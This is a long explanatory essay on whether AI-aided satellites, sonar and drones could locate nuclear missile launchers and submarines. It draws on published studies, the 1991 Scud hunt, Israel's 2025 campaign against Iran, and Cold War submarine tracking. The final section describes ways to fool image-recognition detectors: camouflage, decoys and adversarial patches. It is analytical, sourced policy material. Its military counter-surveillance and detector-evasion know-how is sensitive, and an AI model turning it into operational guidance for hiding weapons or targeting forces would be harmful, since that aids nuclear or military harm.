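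Following launchers continuously requires radar, preferably two kinds. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes a detailed picture of the ground and works best on stationary objects. Moving-target radar detects moving objects by the small change they cause in the frequency of the radar echo, much as a siren changes pitch as it passes. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite moves hundreds of times faster than any lorry, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has detected cars travelling at only 8 km/h. When a vehicle stops, moving-target radar loses it, and the searcher has to find it again with SAR.

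Such a system used to be too expensive. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office study of radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. The most capable design, with 21 satellites, would have cost $33–46 billion to build and about as much again to run for 20 years. Even then, it could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about a billion dollars.

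Radar satellites have become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18, which cost $5–10 million each and have a resolution as fine as 25 centimetres. Launch prices have also fallen, from about $65,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could monitor the Earth's surface persistently.

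The saving is smaller than it looks, however, because an ICEYE satellite can image only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as one of the large satellites in the 2007 study. Matching one large satellite would take about a hundred small ones, which would cost between half a billion and a billion dollars, not much less than the large one. But the small satellites would pass over a given place more often, and an enemy would find it much harder to shoot them all down.

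MacDonald (2021), in a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked out what it would take to track launchers well enough to attack them. He repeatedly simulated several groups of radar satellites to see how often they would detect a moving launcher. He then modelled how quickly uncertainty about the launcher's position would grow between detections, and how many warheads it would take to cover the area where it might be. Depending on the conditions, the searcher needed 50 satellites or more, and the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars. At $300 billion, a system tracking 100 launchers would cost $3 billion per launcher.

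AI might reduce this cost by using the satellites better. A small radar can image only a fraction of the ground it passes over, so operators must choose where to point it. If software predicts that a launcher is on one of three roads, the radar can image only those roads. The blogger pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do so much of the design and engineering work that large satellite networks would cost a small fraction of what they do now. A country with a clear lead in AI might then need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. His forecast depends on factories and tests speeding up along with the design work, and he concedes that the need for physical experiments would eventually limit the pace.

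### Picking a launcher out of the traffic

Even if satellites could photograph every road at once, somebody would still have to find the launchers in the pictures. Suppose a country has 100 launchers on the move and 5 million lorries, buses and tankers that look roughly similar from above. A very good detector might recognise 95 of the launchers and wrongly flag only 0.1 per cent of the other vehicles. It would still raise 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in fifty of the 5,095 vehicles it flagged would be a launcher.

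Engineers could cut the false alarms to 100 by making the detector strict enough to mistake only one ordinary vehicle in 50,000 for a launcher, but it would then miss more of the real launchers, especially those under netting or half hidden by trees. Checking the list by hand takes too long. If 100 analysts divided up the pictures and spent a minute on each, they would need about 51 minutes, and a launcher could drive more than 40 kilometres in that time.

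Sensor fusion helps a great deal. Suppose a second sensor, perhaps one that detects radio signals or heat, confirms 90 per cent of real launchers and only 1 per cent of ordinary vehicles. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, the list shrinks to about 86 launchers and 50 false alarms. An attacker with enough warheads might strike all 136.

But the second check has also rejected nine or ten real launchers, so 14 are now missed instead of 5. A third sensor like the second would remove nearly all the remaining false alarms but leave only 77 of the 100 launchers on the list. That would be a very good result for an army hunting conventional missiles, but a government that fears nuclear retaliation would still worry about the 23 it had missed.

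Different sensors are also unlikely to make independent mistakes. A tanker with the same length and number of axles as a launcher is likely to look like one in both camera and radar images, and a well-made decoy is designed to do so. Decoys can also exploit errors specific to image-recognition software.

An alternative to searching for launchers is to track them from the moment they leave their garrisons. If satellites never lose sight of a launcher, nobody has to pick it out from 5 million other vehicles. Tracking can also reduce false alarms. A suspicious lorry that spends the afternoon delivering to supermarkets is probably not a launcher. Software can easily keep a record of it, which would be tedious for people to do, so that it does not raise the same alarm the next day.

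But the software has to keep track of each launcher through every gap between satellite passes. Suppose that satellites pass every ten minutes and that the software correctly matches a vehicle to its earlier position 99 times in 100. After five hours on the road, it would still be tracking only about three-quarters of the launchers. A tunnel with several exits or a busy lorry park would lower that share. Once the software has confused two vehicles, it may go on accurately tracking the wrong one.

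### What the crews can do

Most countermeasures to these methods are cheap, at least in money. Many of those in the table come from Fetter and Sankaran, and the rest follow from how the sensors work.

| Detection method | What it relies on | How a crew can defeat it | Cost to the hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera satellites | Shape and shadow, in daylight and clear weather | Move at night or under cloud; use netting; make the launcher look like an ordinary lorry | Low for timing and netting, higher for a new vehicle |
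| SAR satellites | Radar echo, at any hour | Move between passes; use radar-absorbing covers, decoys or jammers | Very low for timing; jamming also shows that something is there |
| Moving-target radar | Movement against still ground | Stop when a satellite is overhead, or drive among other traffic | Lost time |
| Radio interception | Signals that several satellites can locate together | Use landlines, lasers or very short transmissions; set up decoy transmitters | Low in money, but a silent crew is harder to command |
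| Sensors planted near roads | Sound, vibration or heat at close range | Patrol the roads and vary the routes | Soldiers' time |
| Watching garrisons | Signs that crews are about to leave | Keep some launchers away from base; build tunnels | Wear, fuel and construction |

Fetter and Sankaran use decoy transmitters to illustrate how lopsided the costs can be. They think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoys for each real transmitter and use generative AI to produce false messages that an eavesdropper could hardly tell from real ones.

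The simplest measure is to stay under cover while a satellite is overhead. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a crew can work out these times in advance. Even on the most optimistic assumptions, the moving-target radar in the 2007 Congressional Budget Office study could have watched fairly fast vehicles only 40 to 67 per cent of the time, so a crew would have had at least a third of the day to move outside its view. MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that other researchers underestimate how much habits like this help and tacitly assume that launchers are badly run. He argues that simple changes in routine are enough to keep mobile missiles safe today, and he expects technical countermeasures, some already in service, to protect them for some time after that.

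MacDonald has disagreed for several years with two of the best-known writers on the other side. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making it harder for states to protect their nuclear arsenals, and that the United States should improve its ability to destroy such forces. MacDonald and Rachel Carr, who was also at MIT, objected in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (2018) that this argument considered only the searcher's improvements. They wrote that sensors would get better but so would the methods of defeating them, and that nobody could tell who was gaining without comparing the two.

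Lieber and Press replied that countermeasures work but that the crews' job has become much harder. A few decades ago, a crew deep inside its own country had little reason to fear being watched. Now it has to time its movements around a growing number of radar satellites, watch for roadside sensors and anticipate whatever else the enemy may have. Lieber and Press expected rich countries to cope with this better than poor ones.

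Both sides have a point, and which one is right may depend on how many satellites there are. A timetable of satellite passes is very useful to crews when there are 20 radar satellites, but it stops helping once there are so many that one is always overhead. Long before then, crews would have less time to move safely and would make more mistakes. They could respond by hardly moving, but if a launcher stays in one place for a week, an enemy who learns its location from a spy has plenty of time to aim at it.

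The cost comparison also favours the hider less than $3 billion per launcher suggests. Lieber and Press pointed out that the United States will buy better sensors, faster communications and more precise weapons anyway, to win conventional wars. The extra cost of using them against nuclear launchers might therefore be modest.

Fetter and Sankaran fall between the two camps on land-based forces. They think a capable state should be able to defeat persistent surveillance with camouflage, concealment and deception, but they are much less sure that its government would trust these measures enough to forgo more missiles.

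### North Korea's roads and China's launchers

In their 2017 article, Lieber and Press tested their argument on North Korea by mapping how much of the country's road network an enemy's remote sensors could observe. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, found the analysis impressive but thought it could lead readers to overestimate how vulnerable mobile launchers are in general. Lieber and Press admitted in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China.

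North Korea is about the easiest case for a searcher. China is about 80 times as large and Russia about 140 times. Radar aircraft flying off the North Korean coast or over South Korea can see deep into North Korea without crossing the border. Aircraft outside China and Russia can't see as far as central China or Siberia, and aircraft flying over those regions would have to get past air defences. Satellites can reach everywhere, but each can image only a limited area on a pass. A map of the roads an enemy could watch also doesn't show how many launchers it would find, because a launcher in a tunnel beside a watched road is still hidden.

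The best-known estimate for China is by the Chinese scholar Wu (2020), whose *Living with Uncertainty* used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate what China could still fire after an enemy's first strike. The model covered a hypothetical Soviet attack in 1984 and hypothetical American attacks in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases, China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured". China had lived with this for decades, so Wu concluded that its leaders have a very low standard for effective deterrence. They seem to have thought that a fair chance of retaliation was enough to deter an enemy.

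If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers, five would survive on average. If the chances are independent, the attacker would destroy all 100 in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. At 80 per cent, an average of 20 would survive, and at 60 per cent, 40. The result therefore depends heavily on the chance of detection, which is also the number outsiders know least about.

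*Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, has since applied Wu's model to China's 2025 arsenal and to a larger one that China might have in 2035. It assumes that in a crisis the mobile launchers would leave their garrisons for underground sites, which gives American sensors several chances to detect them on the way.

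In peacetime, with the launchers at their bases, very few would survive an American attack. More would survive on high alert, but in the 2030s that would still mean at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads between them. Even if China had loaded all its new silos, they would add no surviving missiles today and only two or three in 2035.

Thirty warheads would still cause a catastrophe, since each has a yield of 425 kilotons, nearly 30 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. CSIS is more worried about missile defence, because supporters of a better American shield think it should be able to stop an attack of about that size. A president who believed in the shield might therefore fear 30 surviving warheads less than one who did not.

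The estimate of 22 launchers depends on American sensors continuing to improve and on the detection probabilities in Wu's study. If MacDonald is right that researchers assume careless crews, the real number could be much higher. CSIS also doubts that the United States could carry out such an attack. It would have to keep perhaps half of its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, and the rest would be too few. Conventional cruise missiles could make up some of the shortage, but many cannot reach deep into China, and a war, for example over Taiwan, might already have used them up.

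So the models of North Korea and China do not really contradict MacDonald's work. North Korea's launchers are vulnerable because the country is small and easy to watch from outside. China's are vulnerable mainly because they spend most of their time in garrisons. China could change that without new technology by sending more of them out more often.

### Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2025

No country has ever tried to destroy another's nuclear launchers in a war. The nearest examples are two campaigns against conventional missiles.

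In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 90 modified Soviet-designed Scud missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The United States and its allies controlled the air and sent many aircraft to look for the launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about 80. After the war, the US Air Force's official survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. The crews seem to have mostly hit decoys, fuel tankers and other vehicles that looked like launchers on radar or infrared screens. Aircrews sighted launchers 42 times but could make them out well enough to drop bombs only eight times.

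Here the false-alarm problem arose with human detectors. The crews were searching a desert at night for a few dozen vehicles, and nearly everything they found was something else. The search may still have been useful. Iraq's rate of fire fell after the first days of the war, perhaps partly because its launcher crews spent more time hiding.

The 1991 Scud hunt still shapes opinion about mobile missiles, but it may be misleading. Political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, cited by CSIS, argue that the intelligence and the stakes were very different from those in a hunt for nuclear weapons. Iraq's missiles were inaccurate and carried conventional explosives, and the United States had not spent years studying how their crews operated. A country planning for nuclear war would prepare much more thoroughly.

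Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025, Operation Rising Lion, came closer to that standard. Israel had spent years gathering intelligence on Iran's missile force. Its agents had infiltrated the Iranian military and smuggled attack drones into the country. Israel attacked Iran's missile launchers and missile storage sites along with its nuclear sites. According to CSIS, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's prewar force. Israel also claimed to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran's first two retaliatory waves contained about 150 missiles, and the next ones only tens.

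If the claim is accurate, about 240 launchers survived, but it is hard to say how many of them kept firing. Crews may have stayed in hiding, run out of missiles because Israel had bombed the stores, or been saving missiles for a longer war. The figure of 120 comes from the attacker. In 1991 the attackers' figures were badly wrong, although the cameras of 2025 should have made it easier to tell a launcher from a tanker truck.

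How much AI contributed is also uncertain. CSIS attributes the results to spying, preparation and precise weapons, and its explanation does not include AI. Image-recognition software would have been useful for sorting drone video and satellite pictures, but it did not have to find a launcher if a spy had already reported the location. An outsider cannot tell from the number of launchers destroyed whether software or spies found them.

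Israel's campaign against Iran's launchers probably understates how hard it would be to find Chinese or Russian ones. Israel soon had aircraft and drones over Iran that could wait for a launcher to appear. CSIS does not think the United States could count on similar control of the air in a war with China. Iran also had to keep using its launchers to have any effect, and the bright flame from each launch showed where the launcher was. A nuclear launcher can stay hidden until the one time it fires, and finding it then would be too late to stop the launch.

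Israel could also destroy the launchers gradually, since each one it hit meant fewer missiles landing on its cities. A state trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to hit nearly all the launchers within minutes of one another, before the remaining crews received an order to fire. Against a nuclear power, a campaign that left two-thirds of the launchers intact would have been a disaster for the attacker.

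Small nuclear powers may still find it alarming. North Korea is smaller than Iran, and its enemies have studied its missile force for decades. Ludvik notes that stronger states have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear arsenals several times but never carried one out. Fear of a conventional war, the role of allies and geography helped stop them, and better detection removes none of these.

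## Can AI make submarines visible?

AI can find faint patterns in sensor data, but sensors record much less from a submarine at depth than from a missile launcher on a road. The launcher reflects sunlight and radar, and the hard part is distinguishing it from lorries. Almost nothing from a submarine a hundred metres down reaches a satellite. Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radar waves within a few centimetres of the surface. Blue-green light travels further, but even in clear water most of it is lost within a few dozen metres.

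Navies search for submarines mainly with sonar because low-frequency sound can travel hundreds of kilometres through the ocean. A moving nuclear submarine always makes some of this sound because its pumps, turbines and propeller vibrate.

### Listening for a quiet boat

Passive sonar is a set of underwater microphones. It does not reveal the listener, but it gives only the direction of a sound, so the listener has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. It works even against a silent boat, but the boat can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it may have time to leave.

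Passive sonar has been losing range as submarines become quieter, according to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025). The US Navy expected this trend. It developed a low-frequency active sonar and fitted it to its surveillance ships, according to an article published by the Naval Submarine League, an American association.

Sea conditions can matter more than a submarine's design in how easily it is detected. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can change by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Off the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can make a sound arrive 100 to 1,000 times weaker.

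In 2021, Chinese navy researchers calculated how far away American sonar could detect a Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, between two Japanese islands. Stefanick reproduces their results.

| Sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Microphones towed by a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Long array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

The researchers estimated the ranges from published details of the sonars and a model of how sound spreads in deep water, but did not test them against a real submarine. The strait is about 250 kilometres wide, so two or three seabed arrays might cover it against a fast-moving submarine. In the worst conditions, covering it against a slow one would take 25 arrays.

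Machine learning could extend these ranges somewhat. A network trained on recordings can learn to distinguish a submarine's combination of faint tones from a fishing boat's. But a sonar system may make a million decisions an hour about whether a signal is a target or noise. If it wrongly reports a target once in 100,000 decisions, it raises 240 false alarms a day. A stricter setting would reduce false alarms but, as with launchers, would miss more real targets.

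Stefanick finds that neural networks work best when engineers combine them with older methods and a physical model of the ocean. Even then, published systems do worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise. He wrote this by early 2024, and the software has improved a great deal since. But no program can recover information that the noise has destroyed, and outsiders do not know how close naval sonar already is to that limit.

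Training data is another difficulty, because a network trained on summer recordings from one sea may do badly there in winter. CIMSEC's *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI* describes an experiment at Brigham Young University that used a program to identify the type of seabed from sound. Changes in how fast sound travelled at different depths shifted the program's accuracy by up to 20 per cent. A navy is better placed than its rivals to record its home waters in every season.

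### Magnetism, wakes and laser light

The other methods rely on weaker or shorter-range signals.

| Method | Physical signal | Main limit | What AI could improve | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic sensors | A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field | About 1 km | Removing known background | How quickly the field weakens |
| Radar aimed at wakes | Disturbed water alters the surface | Works best on fast, shallow boats in light wind | Finding weak patterns in many images | A wake too faint to mark the surface |
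| Lidar, or laser ranging | Light reflected from the hull | At most about 200 m deep, under clear skies | Sorting real echoes from clutter | Cloud, and absorption by water |
| Trailing drones | Sound heard at close range | Battery life and short-range communication | Steering and tracking without a crew | The energy a small hull can store |

A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it at six kilometres instead of one would require roughly 216 times the sensitivity. Some researchers claim that new quantum sensors could achieve this. A sensor that sensitive would also respond to much smaller magnetic objects nearby, so decoys would be easier to make. Magnetic sensors are more useful for confirming a sonar contact than for searching an ocean.

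Both superpowers have been interested in submarine wakes since the 1970s. A submarine leaves turbulence and underwater waves, which sometimes alter the surface enough to show up in synthetic aperture radar images. Chinese researchers simulated the effect in 2017 and found that radar could identify the wake under suitable conditions. Detection became much less likely when the submarine was slow or deep, when the wind was strong, or when the radar was too far away relative to the radar's own speed. A missile submarine on patrol moves slowly and stays deep, and a satellite is hundreds of kilometres away.

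Lidar attracted attention when Chinese scientists proposed an ocean-research satellite mission called Guanlan, which they described as a step towards a "transparent ocean". Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that some lidar can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, a range that includes typical operating depths. That is hard to achieve from orbit. If each metre of clear water removes 5 per cent of the light, a pulse keeps about 0.6 per cent of its strength after travelling 50 metres down and back, and about a billionth after travelling 200 metres down and back.

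The laser would also need a lot of power. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to land three on a submarine while passing over it. At one joule per pulse, that takes a two-kilowatt beam to cover a single line across the sea. With lines 100 metres apart, covering a strip ten kilometres wide would take 200 kilowatts and could still miss a submarine lying between two lines. Clouds cover the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the time, and each cloudy spell would interrupt tracking.

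The Chinese work on the strait, on wakes and on Guanlan consists of calculations, a simulation and a mission design. None of it tested an AI system against a submarine at sea.

### Drones that follow a submarine

Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only briefly. In his scenario, underwater drones then follow the submarines. AI would help because a drone has to avoid reefs and fishing nets and work out a submarine's course from the direction of its sound alone, without help from a crew.

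Energy is a harder problem. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy used the published specifications of a large American drone to calculate its range with an advanced hydrogen power system. At 9.3 km/h, it could travel 2,780 kilometres, which would take about twelve days. At 19 km/h, it would last about 30 hours. A missile submarine stays out for months and can speed up at any time.

Drones could work in relays, but each must be within signalling range of the next. Stefanick assumes a range of ten kilometres, which he thinks is too generous for a covert message. At that range, covering 10 million square kilometres of open ocean would take about 100,000 drones on station, with many more in transit or under repair. Doubling the range would cut the number on station to 25,000.

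This calculation is much less reassuring for a submarine leaving a known port, where a few dozen drones might be enough to detect it. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that a missile submarine would have trouble detecting the drones. Small, slow drones are hard to hear, and using active sonar would reveal the submarine's position. But a drone slow enough to be quiet can easily fall behind, and the submarine's navy can use active sonar to search for drones near the port, since the navy does not need to hide there.

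### When the United States could follow Soviet submarines

Submarines have been vulnerable before. Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) describes how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, when many analysts thought it was impossible.

The system began with microphones on the seabed. Sound travels more slowly as water gets colder with depth, then faster again as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the slow layer in between and can stay trapped there for hundreds of kilometres. The American network, SOSUS, picked up sound in this layer and used extensive signal processing to remove noise. It gave aircraft and attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, a rough area to search rather than an exact position.

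Soviet submarines of the 1960s were noisy, and their missiles had a short range. To threaten the United States from their northern bases, they had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. An American attack submarine could wait there, detect one and sometimes follow it for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the Soviet boats they were trailing.

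The Soviet navy escaped American tracking mainly by changing where its submarines went. In the 1970s it introduced the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet coast. The first Deltas entered service about five years after the first Yankees, the class they improved on, though Yankees kept patrolling for many years. A new missile takes most of a decade to develop, so work on the Delta's had probably begun before Soviet commanders knew how often the Americans were following their submarines.

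The Deltas no longer had to cross the gap, and Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them in home waters, which became known as bastions. Sound also travelled less far in these shallow waters than in the deep Atlantic. The United States responded in the 1980s with ships towing long microphone arrays and with temporary seabed sensors. At times during the Cold War it also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, and learned a great deal about Soviet patrols. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, said the navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were".

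Jeremiah's confidence is evidence that the tracking was good, but it was never tested in a disarming attack. Much of the record is still secret, and Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked. They show, however, that a navy can believe its submarines are hidden when they are not. The precedent suggests that better processing with AI matters most against submarines that are already noisy and have to pass through a known place.

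### Stefanick's search, and what AI would change

Stefanick calculates how long it would take to find missile submarines that had already left port. In his example, five Russian or Chinese boats patrol 3 million square kilometres of home waters, each in its own known area. Two American attack submarines search each area at 10 km/h and detect everything within 10 km, with no false alarms and no one trying to stop them.

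If the missile submarines stayed still, the searchers would cover everything in 63 days. A moving boat can wander into water the searchers have already checked, so the chance of finding it after t days is:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−t/63)

After 60 days, the chance of having found all five submarines is about 10 per cent, and after 180 days it is 77 per cent. If AI doubled the detection range to 20 kilometres, the 60-day figure would rise to about 45 per cent. Doubling the range would be a remarkable improvement in sonar, but a 45 per cent chance would still be a poor basis for an attack that has to destroy every boat at once. The searchers would also have to keep following the first boats they found while looking for the others.

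Running the search against both Russia and China would take 20 of the roughly 50 attack submarines the United States had in 2022. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would badly want those 20 for sinking ships and protecting its aircraft carriers.

The example leaves out everything the defender could do. A defender with seabed sensors can search for the hunters while they search for its missile submarines. If a hunter needs 60 days on average to find its target and the sensors need 20 to detect it, the defender finds the hunter first three times in four. Even a hunter that has found its target is not safe, because the missile submarine can lead it past friendly sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing".

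Decoys slow the search further. The defender can play a recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and shallow water helps by removing the high frequencies that would give the recording away at long range. If a hunter meets a decoy after every 20 hours of searching and spends ten hours checking it, the search takes 50% longer. A Russian design bureau has advertised a drone called Surrogat-V that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres, though it is unclear whether the navy uses it. AI could make such decoys more convincing, but Stefanick expects the improvement to fall short of a revolution because simple recordings already work.

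In *US Submarine Force Should Be Silent No More*, Clark proposes similar tricks for American submarines. Small drones would imitate a submarine's tones, while others would make enough noise to mask both the real submarines and the decoys. Jamming satellites is less straightforward. A fairly weak light at the sea surface could swamp the faint return of a lidar pulse, but faking a convincing radar image requires knowing the satellite's position very precisely.

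A navy can also attack the sensors. Seabed arrays need cables, which are hard to guard. Stefanick says Russia has developed specialised means of disrupting Norway's undersea surveillance, and he cites a 2021 report of unexplained cuts to that network's cables. Clark and Walton's 2023 study *Fighting into the Bastions* recommends that the United States map rivals' undersea sensors before a war so that drones can destroy them when one begins. If a network is built around monitoring a strait, losing a few arrays could let submarines pass through it undetected again.

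Stefanick concludes that ballistic missile submarines are likely to remain reliable retaliatory forces for 20 years and beyond. New sensors and drones are easier to supply and repair near home than across an ocean, so he expects this technology to protect submarines sooner than it threatens them.

### The case for an observable ocean

Other specialists are less confident. *Transparent Oceans?*, a report in an Australian series on nuclear submarines, warns in its subtitle that the task of countering new detection methods "may be insuperable". Its foreword contrasts this with an earlier report in the series by the naval historian Norman Friedman, who expected the submarines to become less vulnerable. Both sides expect navies to learn much more about the ocean, but Friedman argues that a submarine's captain can also use that knowledge to choose places where sonar works badly.

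Pimpale objects on grounds of cost. As with the satellites for tracking launchers, he expects AI to make the hardware far cheaper, perhaps by a factor of ten, so that a leading state could afford radar, lidar and drones all at once. If he is right, the quantity of hardware needed to find submarines would protect them less. Stefanick's 100,000 drones are impractical at today's prices but might not be at a tenth of them. However, cheaper lasers still would not penetrate cloud, and cheaper drones would still have to signal for support through ten kilometres of water. Pimpale's argument would be stronger if AI also discovered a better way to sense submarines, which nobody can rule out.

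Whether AI can make submarines visible depends partly on how slowly the other side responds. Stefanick expects the United States, China and Russia to improve at roughly the same pace, and thinks rivals would notice a surveillance system covering an ocean long before it was ready. The Soviet Union had most of a decade to move its submarines out of reach. A state facing a rival with a large AI lead might have only a few years to respond, although it can build decoys much faster than a new missile.

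Governments have to plan further ahead than either forecast. According to a second article from the Naval Submarine League, the new American Columbia-class submarines will serve until 2080, and drones and data fusion could threaten them before then. Australia faces the same problem with the nuclear-powered attack submarines it is acquiring under AUKUS, its defence pact with Britain and the United States. The first of these are meant to last into the 2060s. AUKUS is also funding AI-enabled networks to find other countries' submarines, according to *Rewriting the Rules of Submarine Stealth* (2024).

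### Why geography makes the contest unequal

American missile submarines sail from their bases straight into the Atlantic and Pacific, where they can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres. Searching an area ten times the size of a Russian or Chinese bastion takes about ten times as long. The United States can therefore leave its missile submarines largely unescorted and use the rest of its fleet for other work.

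Britain can also hide its submarines in the open ocean, but it keeps only one on patrol at a time, so an enemy that managed to follow that boat out of port would not need to find any others.

Russia and China have to send their submarines past American allies or keep them close to home. Finland's entry into NATO put the alliance's territory within 200 kilometres of Russia's most sensitive northern submarine bases. Chinese boats leaving Hainan travel about 500 kilometres to reach the deeper parts of the South China Sea. The Bohai Gulf, another possible hiding place, is 18 metres deep on average, and a missile submarine's hull is about 13 metres across. China's newest submarine missile, with an estimated range of 9,000 to 10,000 kilometres, can reach part of the continental United States from either place, so the boats have less need to leave.

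Foreign observers disagree about how well China's missile submarines would survive. The Strategist's *China’s deep difficulty* (2025) argues that no other country's submarines are nearly as quiet and reliable as those of the United States. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were still too quiet for the US Navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun. He wanted an American submarine to follow each one from the moment it left port, the method that had worked against the Soviet Union.

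In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. China also needs ships, aircraft and attack submarines to guard the area, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Tides of Change* (2018) predicts that this need will become an important driver of China's conventional build-up. Neighbouring countries could easily see the same ships and aircraft as an attempt to dominate the region, and arm in response.

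## Can camouflage and decoys fool the AI itself?

A missile launcher cannot escape sensors as a submarine can, but its crew may be able to mislead the software that analyzes the images. Researchers have fooled image-recognition programs for more than a decade, mostly by altering digital images. Fooling them with a real object seen from above has proved much harder.

### How a detector's mistakes differ from an analyst's

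An analyst looking for launchers knows that they carry long, heavy missiles and so need many axles and roads that can bear their weight. A neural network lacks this background knowledge. Training adjusts its settings to respond to whatever separated launchers from other things in the example pictures. That may be the shape of the vehicle, but it may also be a shade of paint or the concrete the launchers were parked on. A network that relies on the concrete can miss a launcher on grass, even though the grass would not mislead an analyst.

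An opponent can also cause errors deliberately by exploiting how a network adds up evidence. Suppose a simple detector adds a small contribution from every pixel to a total score and reports a launcher if the score is high enough. Changing one pixel's brightness by one per cent might move the score by only 0.001. But if a picture has 10,000 pixels and every change moves the score in the same direction, the score moves by 10. This changes the program's answer even though the picture looks the same to a person. Szegedy and colleagues described this weakness in neural networks in 2013, and researchers are still finding it in new ones.

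A launcher's crew can change only the vehicle and the ground around it, not the pixels in an enemy's satellite picture. The change has to work from many directions, in any light and at whatever resolution the satellite has. But if no person will look at the picture, the change can be obvious to the human eye.

Counter-AI methods differ in what they alter and in whether they would also fool an analyst.

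| Method | What it alters | Would it fool an analyst too? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multispectral camouflage | How the real vehicle looks in visible light, infrared and radar | Often | Matching the background in every band at once is difficult |
| Physical decoys | The number of objects that look like targets | Often | A decoy has to heat up, move and keep company like the original |
| Designed patterns | How a program reads a vehicle that is still in plain view | Seldom | The effect may vanish at a new angle or height, or with a new program |
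| Corrupted data | The pictures a program learns from or receives | Sometimes | The hider needs access to the data or control over what the sensors see |

### Camouflage and decoys

Multispectral camouflage uses coatings, nets and insulation to disguise a vehicle in several kinds of light at once, but some trace of the vehicle usually remains. In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces with three cameras on a drone. One recorded 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, which can distinguish green paint from leaves. Another measured polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which brings out the edges of man-made surfaces. The third recorded heat. The team collected 3,726 sets of pictures of camouflaged tanks, jeeps and missile vehicles, each vehicle filling at most about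 0.03 per cent of the frame, and used four-fifths of the sets for training.

On the remaining pictures, the polarisation camera alone found 62 per cent of the vehicles, the multispectral camera 59 per cent and the heat camera 52 per cent. Each made different errors. The heat camera could miss a metal tank because bare metal gives off little infrared, while the multispectral camera sometimes mistook vegetation for a vehicle. The team then combined the results, accepting a vehicle if at least two cameras detected it or if one detected it with very high confidence. This found 70 per cent of the vehicles, and about one report in ten was false.

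A disarming strike would need to find far more than 70 per cent, and real searches would probably do worse than this test. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the program's training had already covered these vehicles and this kind of netting. A satellite hundreds of kilometres up would also record much less detail than a drone.

Decoys give the searcher more things to check without changing the real vehicle. Robitaille (2025), in a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, puts the price of a conventional decoy at €30,000 to €150,000. At the top price, 400 decoys would cost €60 million, and a detector that rejected nine in ten would still leave 40 among the real targets.

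A decoy has to behave like a real target as well as look like one. Image-recognition software can detect wrong shadows, textures and proportions, and many decoys do not warm up and cool down as a real vehicle does. Decoys also need plausible locations. Robitaille notes that during the 1999 Kosovo war, the Serbian army put some of its decoys, which included inflatable bridges, in places with no roads. A program that tracked a fake missile launcher for a month could identify it as a dummy if it never moved or had no guards or fuel lorries. Some companies now sell robotic decoys that move, which solves part of this problem but raises the price.

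### Printed patterns seen from above

An adversarial patch is a computer-generated pattern designed to make a detector misread whatever carries it. Researchers usually start with a detector they can study, use software to adjust the pattern until the detector's confidence drops, and then test the pattern in digital images or print it.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) digitally pasted patterns designed to fool the detector onto car roofs in overhead pictures. The detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding the cars and penalises false alarms, fell from 56 to 6. A random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20, so covering the roof with any pattern accounted for about 36 of the 50 points lost.

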